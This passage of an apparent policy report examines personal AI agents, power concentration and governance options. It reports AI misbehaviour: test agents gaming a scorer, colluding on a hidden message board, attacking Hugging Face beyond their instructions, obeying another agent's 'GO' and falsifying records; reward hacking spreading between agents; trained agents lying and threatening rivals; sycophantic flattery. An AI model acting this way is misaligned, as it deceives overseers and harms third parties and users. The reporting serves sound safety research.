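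The promise would also be hard to keep. If laboratories that devote too little computing power to self-improvement fall behind, each has a reason to take machines away from its customers whenever a rival might be doing the same. This is a commitment problem like that of the two countries dividing a province. Goodman adds that the companies would decide how to divide the computing power, with no outside authority to hold them to it. Zuckerberg asks laboratories to watch a self-improving AI's objectives and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour, but he doesn't say who would stop a laboratory that carried on.

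He says a self-improving AI pursues its own goals "by definition", and thinks this isn't inherently harmful as long as the balance of power favours people. But he has just warned that self-improvement could destroy that balance. The definition is also doubtful. A company could tell an obedient AI, as it might tell a human engineer, to make the AI's algorithms more efficient, and the extra power would then belong to the company. People outside the company would lose their share of power whether the AI pursued its own goals or the company's.

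Effective computing power does not translate directly into power over people. A government can cut off a data centre's electricity as long as officials recognise the danger and are willing to act, and a hundredfold gain in thinking doesn't provide a hundred times as many factories or soldiers. MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers. They recommend acting before AI research accelerates, by spreading data centres and the chip supply across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would make a lead harder to hide and easier to interrupt, but it would not by itself stop a company from using its own machines for AI self-improvement.

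### When nobody needs people's work

People could also lose their power slowly, without a takeover and with every agent working as promised. Ball's point that rulers have always depended on their subjects' labour also applies to employers. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison with oil states to companies. They expect companies to begin by hiring fewer junior employees, whose work is easiest to automate, and then to replace more senior staff, eventually including executives.

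*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a wider version of this process, in which the economy, culture and the state all stop serving human preferences because they no longer depend on human participation. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) quote the earlier paper's description of the end point, where people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and note that the loss can be relative or absolute.

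A society can look prosperous while some of its members lose ground relative to others. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100 and the owners of capital earn 40. AI then raises the owners' income to 400 and leaves the workers' at 60. Nobody is poorer, but the workers' share has dropped from 60% to 13%. They can buy as much bread as before and probably more medicine, but they will do worse wherever they have to outbid the owners, as they do for land, lawyers and political advertising. If competition from richer people then raises workers' rents faster than their wages, the relative loss becomes an absolute one.

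Zuckerberg expects people to keep their jobs because computing power will always be finite. If people can use it to invent extremely valuable things, using it to automate existing work would be wasteful. This is a reasonable economic argument, and it also explains why a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary: typing would take time away from surgery.

But Zuckerberg argues only that there will be work, not that it will pay well. Suppose an AI can do a year of a bookkeeper's work with $2,000 of computing power. No employer will pay a human much more than that for the same work, however valuable the inventions are. If the AI then becomes 100 times as efficient, as in his account of self-improvement, the cost drops to $20, unless demand for computing power rises enough to push its price back up. This efficiency gain, which threatens his balance of power, also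 weakens his case for jobs.

He also hopes that people will stop needing employers. He expects small groups with superintelligent agents to run companies at significant scale, and mentions custom furniture makers and personal biologists. Some people will surely do well this way, particularly those whose customers want to deal with a human. For everyone else, an agent is no advantage when all their competitors have one. If a million people can ask equally good agents to design a chair, a design will sell for little more than the cost of running the agent. Most of the money will go to whoever owns something the others can't copy, such as a workshop, a famous name or the data centre.

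Personal agents would probably speed up the loss of people's economic leverage. When the tenant uses an agent instead of a $300-an-hour lawyer, she gains and the lawyer loses some work. When the lawyer uses an agent instead of an accountant, the accountant loses work too. Each choice is sensible and nobody has been tricked, but together these choices make everyone's labour less necessary. The tenant would not help herself by refusing, since she would save almost none of the lawyer's work and be worse off against the landlord. She is in a similar position to the firms that replace workers even though all of them lose customers as a result.

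The agents would do more good in politics. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They write that this requires a person or group to sense what is happening, decide what to do, intervene, and have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A citizen's agent could read every page of a city's budget, notice a plan to close her clinic, and find 10,000 other people who used it. This would make them much better at sensing and deciding. To intervene, they would still need something the city has to take into account, such as votes, taxes, property or a right that a court will enforce.

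While officials still depend on people for something, agents can help people use that bargaining power better than before, and may slow its decline. For example, organised citizens could win a public stake in data centres or a share of the profits from automation. Once officials no longer depended on people for anything, the same agents would mainly give them an accurate account of what they were losing. Drago and Laine favour spreading AI widely, but they also want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them.

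The timing therefore matters a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after AGI may be feasible only if people work on them before AI research takes off. Workers can still strike and taxpayers still fund the state, which gives governments reasons, which may later disappear, to grant them a lasting claim on the new wealth. If people receive agents first and leave the question of ownership until their labour has lost its value, even excellent agents will have little to bargain with on their behalf.

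## Do personal agents keep doing what their users want?

So far, this report has assumed that the tenant's agent tries to do what she wants. Scott Alexander objected to this kind of assumption in his 2015 essay against OpenAI's founding plan. He complained that the founders and their interviewer kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman AI, because such questions "presuppose that you can use an AI". If Dr. Evil somehow controlled the first superintelligence, Alexander thought people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because they had no right to expect that anyone would control it.

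Alexander argued that computers do what people tell them to do, which isn't always what people mean. Google's engineers had spent years on Google Maps and tens of millions of people used it every day, yet it still occasionally suggested driving into a canyon. Google could patch the program, but Alexander doubted that an AI more powerful than its makers would let them patch it.

Alexander thought giving everyone the designs would make this danger worse. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world decides when testing ends. In this argument he assumed that AI would pass quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that it would be hard to control. If AI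 improved slowly and stayed easy to control, he saw some benefit in spreading it.

He has since taken back part of this. In a note to his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he writes that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak and let anyone compete with the leading laboratories. People who download an open-weight model can use it, but they can't build a better one without enormous computing power, so the pace of development depends on a few companies with data centres rather than on the most careless hobbyist.

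The correction weakens the case against openness, but it doesn't make AI easier to control. Alexander writes in the same post that "nobody knows how to align AI", including the big companies. He thinks that if they did work it out, their lead of about six months over open models would give their AIs time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare.

### Trust and trustworthiness

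Zuckerberg thinks the market will settle whether people can control their agents. In the Meta essay, he argues that people won't give an agent private details and important tasks unless they trust it, and won't trust it if it acts against their interests. He concludes that by the time billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" superintelligent agents, companies will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. He later says this is true "by definition".

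If trust is defined so that only a trustworthy agent can have it, we can't learn whether users trust their agents by counting users. In the ordinary sense, people trust an agent because of what they have seen it do, but whether it is trustworthy also depends on what it would do in situations they haven't seen.

Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a day for its user, or 7,300 a year, and one task in ten million goes disastrously wrong. On average, a user would go nearly 1,400 years between disasters, so she would have good reason to be satisfied. But if a billion people used the agent, there would be 730,000 disasters a year.

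Zuckerberg could reply that people would hear about 730,000 disasters and demand a better agent. This is the strongest part of his argument. Billions of users will find faults that no laboratory could, as long as the faults occur now and then and somebody recognises them. (The private mode he promises would make this harder, because neither Meta nor outside researchers could look for faults in conversations that users didn't share.)

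Mass use is much less likely to reveal a fault that appears only in circumstances that haven't arisen yet. An agent could answer email and book flights faultlessly for years, and people would learn very little about what it would do if it could empty their bank accounts unnoticed. If all the agents were copies of one model, they might all fail in the same week.

Users may also fail to recognise a fault. The Anthropic employees whose agents haggled over their belongings rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's. People can even prefer the fault. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them too much. They asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their lives with an AI over eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed the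 user's behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the others got one that didn't. People rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

In an experiment like this, people's trust grows as the advice gets worse. Zuckerberg is probably right that people would abandon an agent that lost their money or insulted their friends. But adoption would show that agents had satisfied people on everyday tasks, where they can judge the result. It would be much weaker evidence about rare tasks with high stakes.

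### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and in the process found ways to leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face,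 which had nothing to do with the test.

The attackers accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that they tampered with the public models on its site. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face published its account.

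The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to harm Hugging Face or take over the world. Many already had the correct code, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

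In attacking, the agents went beyond their instructions, so this wasn't an excess of obedience like HAL 9000's. OpenAI had told them to get the code, but it had also told them which weakness to use, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents expected the group's research on cheating to be useful, and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

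Some agents even put the group ahead of their own tasks, running experiments that would probably make them fail those tasks. One hesitated because its instructions didn't cover real companies. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. On the extension-of-will view, it was now acting for the other agent instead of its own principal. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

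This behavior came mainly from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test, so it doesn't show that ordinary users' agents are about to do the same. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during such tests could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But about 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. OpenAI also expects open-weight models to become similarly capable soon, and people who download one can run it without a company's safeguards.

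The incident also counts against Zuckerberg's adoption argument. If the same model can behave so differently with and without its safeguards, then user satisfaction with ChatGPT is evidence that the whole product works, not that OpenAI has aligned the underlying model. OpenAI's own scrutiny failed too. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't understand what it meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

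Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and investigated questions they had agreed with the company. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had. At least 96 of the agents' transcripts contained records the agents had falsified, all apparently as small tests. Summarising the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

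OpenAI responded by pausing some training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. A company that pauses to make its agents safer loses time to any rival that doesn't, so a version of Alexander's worry about Dr. Amoral applies even if nobody publishes anything.

### Cheating that spreads

Zuckerberg hopes that agents with different goals will check one another. At Hugging Face, contact between agents mostly had the opposite effect, but those agents had found the message board because they were already trying to cheat. A controlled experiment can show whether agents that would otherwise have followed the rules also join in the cheating.

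Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and recorded the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade code written just to get past the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the faulty test. In many experiments, agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, which marked each passing program as accepted.

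Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below are all for that model, but they come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
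| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid thinks agents took the acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat, since they often gave it as their reason. The record also showed them how to pass a test that no program could pass without cheating, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

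Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. However, the cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

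Vaid's agents were teammates with the same task, whereas Zuckerberg has rival agents in mind. A rival has a reason to expose cheating, but also to copy it if it works. Suppose a website settles deposit disputes automatically, and landlords' agents discover that it accepts repair bills without checking that anyone did the repairs. The tenant's agent could report this, or it could submit false bills too, in which case the tenant might never learn that she had committed fraud. If the agent behaves like those in these experiments, its choice will depend heavily on what the website accepts, whatever the written rules say.

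Honest agents could reduce cheating by warning others before a cheat is marked as accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, but only 12 did if a teammate had also posted a warning, and two if there were two warnings. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so we can't tell how often agents would behave this way in a real market.

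One result supports Zuckerberg's wish for several laboratories with different models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people can't assume one company's agents will always be the honest ones.

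Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that variety matters because copies of a model tend to fail together. If each reviewer misses one cheat in five, ten reviewers whose mistakes are independent would all miss only about one cheat in ten million, while ten copies that make exactly the same mistakes would still miss one in five. A billion agents from one company may therefore provide little more checking than a single agent.

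Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also describes why developers can't solve this just by making agents less cooperative. Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code with conflicting goals, and they often sabotaged one another. When the company trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. It stopped after Anthropic removed that training and some business-specific training. Making an agent less willing to give way may keep it from joining a swarm, but an agent that never gives way may start a fight its user didn't want.

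### Abilities that belong to no one's agent

Even if every agent obeyed its user, the agents together might do things no user had asked for. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that the first artificial general intelligence may be a network of more limited agents, which they call patchwork AGI, instead of a single system. All of them work at Google DeepMind, and one is Seb Krier, who proposed that agents bargain over delivery trucks and ugly buildings.

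The argument starts from the premise that agents are good at different things. One may be good at searching, another at reading documents and a third at running calculations. A business won't pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist is good enough, so many specialists will exist. Common standards let these agents find one another, hand over tasks and pay for help. The network can then do work that none of its members could do alone.

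Someone might ask an agent for a financial report. That agent could send a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combine the results. If a network could do this across enough kinds of work, it would have general intelligence, though nobody had built a generally intelligent machine. This could happen gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduced a better program for dividing up tasks, and people might not notice. Humans could also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

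Part of this argument quickly became dated. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models couldn't reliably finish software tasks that took a person three hours, whereas some of the agents in OpenAI's test could work for days. The more one agent can do, the less it needs a patchwork. But price is still a reason to use specialists, and even capable agents gain from working together. The Hugging Face attackers were copies of two models, yet they divided the work among themselves. Wijk and colleagues thought the attackers reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

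It is hard to tell whose will a patchwork of agents is extending. Suppose the tenant's agent hires a specialist legal agent, which hires another to examine the photographs, which buys data from a fourth. Each does what its customer asked. If the fourth agent stole the data, the tenant neither ordered the theft nor knew about it, and every agent in the chain can blame another. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands".

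Personal agents may cause harm even when no crime is involved. In some research, pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by observing the market, without communicating. If every landlord in a city told an agent to get a good rent, the agents could settle on rents far above what competition would allow. No landlord would have asked for price-fixing, and an inspector who examined any one agent might find it perfectly aligned with its owner.

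Tomašev and colleagues think a network might still be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can observe what agents send one another more easily than they can understand what happens inside one model. This is plausible where somebody controls the marketplace and keeps records. It is less reassuring when agents meet somewhere their developers never intended, as OpenAI's did.

### When the agent changes what its user wants

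An agent can also bring its user's wishes into line with its actions by changing what she wants. Suppose the tenant shouts at her landlord and calls him a thief. She plans to apologise and accept his offer of $1,400, but first she asks her agent whether she went too far. It tells her that her anger was justified, and she decides to take him to court instead. The agent, which has carried out her wishes at every step, then writes her an excellent claim.

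Cheng and colleagues measured how common such advice is and how it affects people. They collected 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where other users had agreed that the writer was. On average, the 11 AI models they tested sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The forum's verdicts reflect mostly American opinion and some may be wrong, but probably not half of them.

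In the live conversations about real quarrels, people who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who talked to the other version. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people read an AI's answer to somebody else's quarrel and imagined being that person. Those who read a flattering answer rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

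The smaller effects are the better guide, since people knew more about their own quarrels and cared about them. These effects are still large for one conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. The study also compared two AIs without including a group that used no AI, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the flattering AI hardening people's views and how much from the other AI softening them.

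Ordinary use looks less alarming. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give people false beliefs, lead them to judgements that didn't reflect their values, or lead them to let the AI take actions that express those values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

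Even a low rate of severe risk affects many people when an AI is widely used. If an AI had 100 million conversations a day and one in 2,000 carried a severe risk, that would be 50,000 a day. Some users had Claude write every romantic message they sent, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying. A few regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could mostly see only the potential for harm, because the conversations rarely showed what people did next.

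Sharma and colleagues also found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Companies use such approval to train their models, so the market that Zuckerberg relies on to reward good agents could also reward agents that pose this risk. Some users may want to hand over a decision, and the researchers don't regard that as harmful in itself. A person can defer to a doctor and still be acting on her own values.

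The tenant's will can still be her own even when others influence it. Friends, lawyers and books change what people want, and an agent that told her to apologise would be influencing her too. Sharma and colleagues look to a person's deeper values, the principles that guide her across many situations, and treat regret as a sign that she has acted against them. This test works for the people who disowned their messages, but it would miss someone whose values had changed so much that she felt no regret.

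Another test is whether the tenant would still want to go to court if she knew how she had come to want it. If she heard the landlord's side, learned that the developer had trained the agent partly on users' approval, and still wanted to go, it would be reasonable to say that the agent was extending her will. If she would have changed her mind, the agent was carrying out a wish that it had largely produced. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which means many users would probably lack the information this test requires.

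Intent alignment doesn't settle whether personal agents keep doing what their users want, because it takes those wants as given. An agent that made its user easier to please could satisfy Christiano's definition of intent alignment better than one that helped her think.

This influence differs from a friend's because so many people use the same model. A friend's bad advice affects a few people, and other friends may disagree. If a billion people ask copies of one model whether they were right to be angry, the same bias affects all of them. Zuckerberg's balance of power relies on people wanting different things, but a billion agents could make people more alike even if each agent served its user faithfully.

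## What rules could hold such a society together?

No single user can correct a bias that a billion agents share, stop an engineered virus, or stop a war between states. These problems call for rules that bind everyone, and somebody has to enforce them. The most dangerous people will ignore an enforcer that is too weak, but one that is too strong becomes the concentrated power that OpenAI's founders hoped to avoid by spreading AI.

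*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) approaches this dilemma using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. An "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, while a "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to do both but suppresses its people. A country stays in the corridor if its state and the groups that can resist it grow stronger together.

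*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI models to score the strength of each country's state and society. Britain stays in the corridor throughout, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, as their states come to dominate. The Democratic Republic of the Congo ends with a weak state and a weak society. These results fit Acemoglu and Robinson's classification, but the models had probably learned about it from their training data, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

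AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and AI could let them observe nearly everything. But billions of personal agents could generate more activity than officials can follow, and could help their users hide money or invent identities. Bullock and colleagues call this contest a "legibility arms race". Electronic payments have already had both effects. They helped suppress black markets in countries like India, but cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin gave money launderers new options.

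The main proposals for keeping order address different dangers and limit different people's freedom:

| Proposal | Main danger it addresses | Who gives up some freedom | What could undermine it as AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better defences for everyone | Destructive individuals | Mostly buyers of dangerous materials | Attacks that improve faster than defences |
| Staged release of new models | Misuse before defenders are ready | People outside the chosen group | Other developers catching up |
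| Legal open-weight models | Control by companies or governments | Nobody directly, though everyone bears the risk | Models too dangerous to release |
| Traceable, law-following agents | Crimes by agents and abuse by officials | Users who want secrecy or illegal help | Agents that evade the rules |
| Users' rights over their agents | Platforms that shut agents out | Platforms | Standards that fall out of date |
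| Surveillance and global government | Catastrophic attacks and wars | Everyone | Capture of the central power |

### Better defences for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would rather make attacks harder than decide who may own powerful tools. He called this approach d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential (speeding up some technologies more than others). His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

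Most of these defences don't restrict anyone's liberty. A school that filters its air is safer from both natural and deliberately released viruses, without having to monitor its pupils. Better defences also weaken Hobbes's reason for striking first, because people who are hard to hurt have less to fear from a neighbour's growing power.

But defences have to be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin took seriously the possibility that superintelligence was only a few years away, and considered two stronger measures. The first was legal liability, mainly for users, because they decide what an AI does. He suggested extending this liability to people whose equipment an AI takes over and uses to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it.

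He proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if liability wasn't enough. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the three bodies couldn't switch off one country's data centres and leave another's running.

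This is an ingenious way to create a central power that is hard to abuse for private advantage. Abuse is still possible, because any of the three bodies could threaten to stop the world's AI by withholding its signature. The pause would also become less effective as AI became more efficient. If the computation needed for a given model keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a 99% cut would undo about four years of progress. A hundredfold gain from self-improvement, which Zuckerberg considers possible, would cancel the cut.

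Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a less drastic defence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call resilience the most neglected protection against AI's risks. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse instead of relying on blocking access.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at installing fixes. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and they became a core part of defence even though anyone could download them.

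The history is encouraging, but the older tools mostly found flaws, while AI's clearest recent gain in hacking ability is in exploiting them. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds able for a time to bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

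To prevent biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts use AI to try to defeat these controls. Several imperfect barriers can be very effective together. If an attacker has to get past four independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. With 100 attempts a year, that would keep the yearly risk of a successful attack at about 1%.

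If one of the four barriers fails completely, the yearly risk rises to about 10%, which is still far lower than if society relied on a single barrier and lost it. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point against a policy of keeping AI away from the public, which one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat. However, this protection depends on the barriers failing independently. If AI makes an attacker better at everything, so that each barrier stops only 80% of attempts, the yearly risk rises to 15%.

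Resilience also depends on many organisations changing what they do, and Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for arguing that organisations change slowly. For this reason, they expected in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would take decades to transform society. Slow adoption may protect people's jobs, but an attacker can use a new model against a hospital on the day it comes out. They acknowledge this difference, which makes the resilience they recommend harder to achieve.

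Work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-powered attacks has so far been mostly preparatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) announced a project to lay the groundwork for guidance. Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

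Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect of resilience partly on politics. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and find money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to help thousands of small organisations. But a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, and voters may like seeing the burden fall on the companies that created the risk.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic tried to allow time for this kind of preparation through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview first. In June 2026 the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

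By November the arrangement had become a lasting division. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and computer security, while organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Staged release protects people against attackers who would otherwise get a new ability on the same day as defenders. It also takes some freedom from everyone outside the chosen group, including people with harmless questions. Scott Alexander complains in his Astral Codex Ten post about how quickly Fable "seizes up" when asked about biology, though he notes it has become a little more graceful. A biology student can get only limited help, and a company decides whose work is important enough for the full model.

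The head start lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. At the gap that AISI measured for hacking in 2026, that would take four to seven months. Half of organisations patched flaws that attackers were already exploiting within 87 days, or about three months, so the head start could protect many organisations. But the other half took longer, and defenders also need time to find the flaws and write the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient for this reason.

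Zuckerberg would give the government early access to AI models without delaying their public release. In the Meta essay, he proposes giving officials checkpoints from training, along with engineers to help them repair critical systems. If a company trained a model for four months and handed over a version halfway through, officials could begin work two months before the finished model reached anyone.

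Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous the halfway version is. A model may gain much of its hacking ability near the end of training, in which case the government would spend two months finding the easier flaws. The government also doesn't run most hospitals or software companies, so its engineers would have to persuade others to install the repairs. Zuckerberg allows for exceptions, writing that the government may need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems, and that a longer delay may be safer when American laboratories are well ahead of foreign ones.

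His plan also reduces liberty in a less visible way. An AI that finds flaws in a hospital's network can find them in a newspaper's, and the government would receive this ability before anyone who might need protection from it. Anthropic's arrangement gives early access to a company and its partners instead. Either arrangement could be acceptable if an independent body checked how the early recipients used the model, but neither spreading AI nor delaying its release provides such a check.

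Staged release becomes more restrictive if dangerous skills become harder to separate from useful ones. At present Anthropic can limit a few subjects and leave the rest of the model unrestricted. But a model that can run any research project can run a harmful one. If companies responded by restricting general research ability, ordinary people would permanently have weaker AI than approved organisations instead of getting the same AI later, which is the inequality that supporters of distribution fear.

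### Models that no one can take back

Open-weight models make that inequality impossible to enforce. In the summer of 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting them. Alexander, who describes the letter in his Astral Codex Ten post, gives the strongest reason for agreeing with it. A company only lends its customers a closed model, on terms it can change. An open-weight model can truly belong to its user, which Alexander thinks could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". (A yeoman was a farmer who owned the land he worked.)

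This independence puts other people at risk, because anyone can retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. Supporters of open models reply that a ban would leave AI to people willing to break the ban, and that honest people need open models to defend themselves.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. It supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", a condition that may become a ban on the most useful ones. Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If those models became illegal, people could still own an AI, but it would keep falling further behind the ones they could rent.

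The American government's attempt to control encryption is a warning about such bans. The government restricted exports of encryption, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these measures, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Kapoor and Narayanan use this case to argue that governments shouldn't restrict a new technology by default. Encryption is a favourable example for their argument, though, because it mainly protects its users, whereas an AI model can be used both to protect a network and to break into one.

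Alexander doesn't expect open models to remain legal, but he would still have governments wait for a first small disaster before acting. Waiting would save his allies' influence for other causes and give the other side a chance to be right. He thinks the other side deserves that chance because the benefits of ownership would be so great.

The weakest point in this policy is that the first disaster might not be small. Alexander relies on hacking to alarm people sooner. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) discusses an Axios report that AI companies have begun rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack, probably a cyberattack, which they expect within six to twelve months. Lawson, who studies cybersecurity policy, responds that people have made the same predictions for thirty years: a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only then will Washington act.

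A disaster doesn't always produce the law people expect. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized putting any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. For Alexander's policy to work, a government frightened enough to ban open models would also have to limit the ban to the dangerous ones.

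Waiting to ban a dangerous AI model leaves people freer today, but it could also lead to a much harsher policy later. Before a company publishes the model, the government has to stop only that company. Afterwards, thousands of people may have copies, and enforcing a ban would require searching private computers. But a ban now would need limits as well. Kapoor and Narayanan expect each improvement in AI to bring demands for more control, and ask those who favour restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

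### Agents that answer to someone

People could also keep their agents and accept rules about what the agents do. Ball proposes "bounded legibility", under which an AI's high-stakes actions that affect bystanders' bodies or property would be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. Everything else could be private. He thinks people should be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, because free expression requires anonymity.

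The tenant could ask her agent about housing law, complain about her landlord and draft angry letters without telling anyone who she was. If the agent changed the lock on the flat or moved money out of the landlord's account, somebody would have to be able to trace that to her. A car's number plate similarly helps the police find the owner after an accident without showing them where she has been all week.

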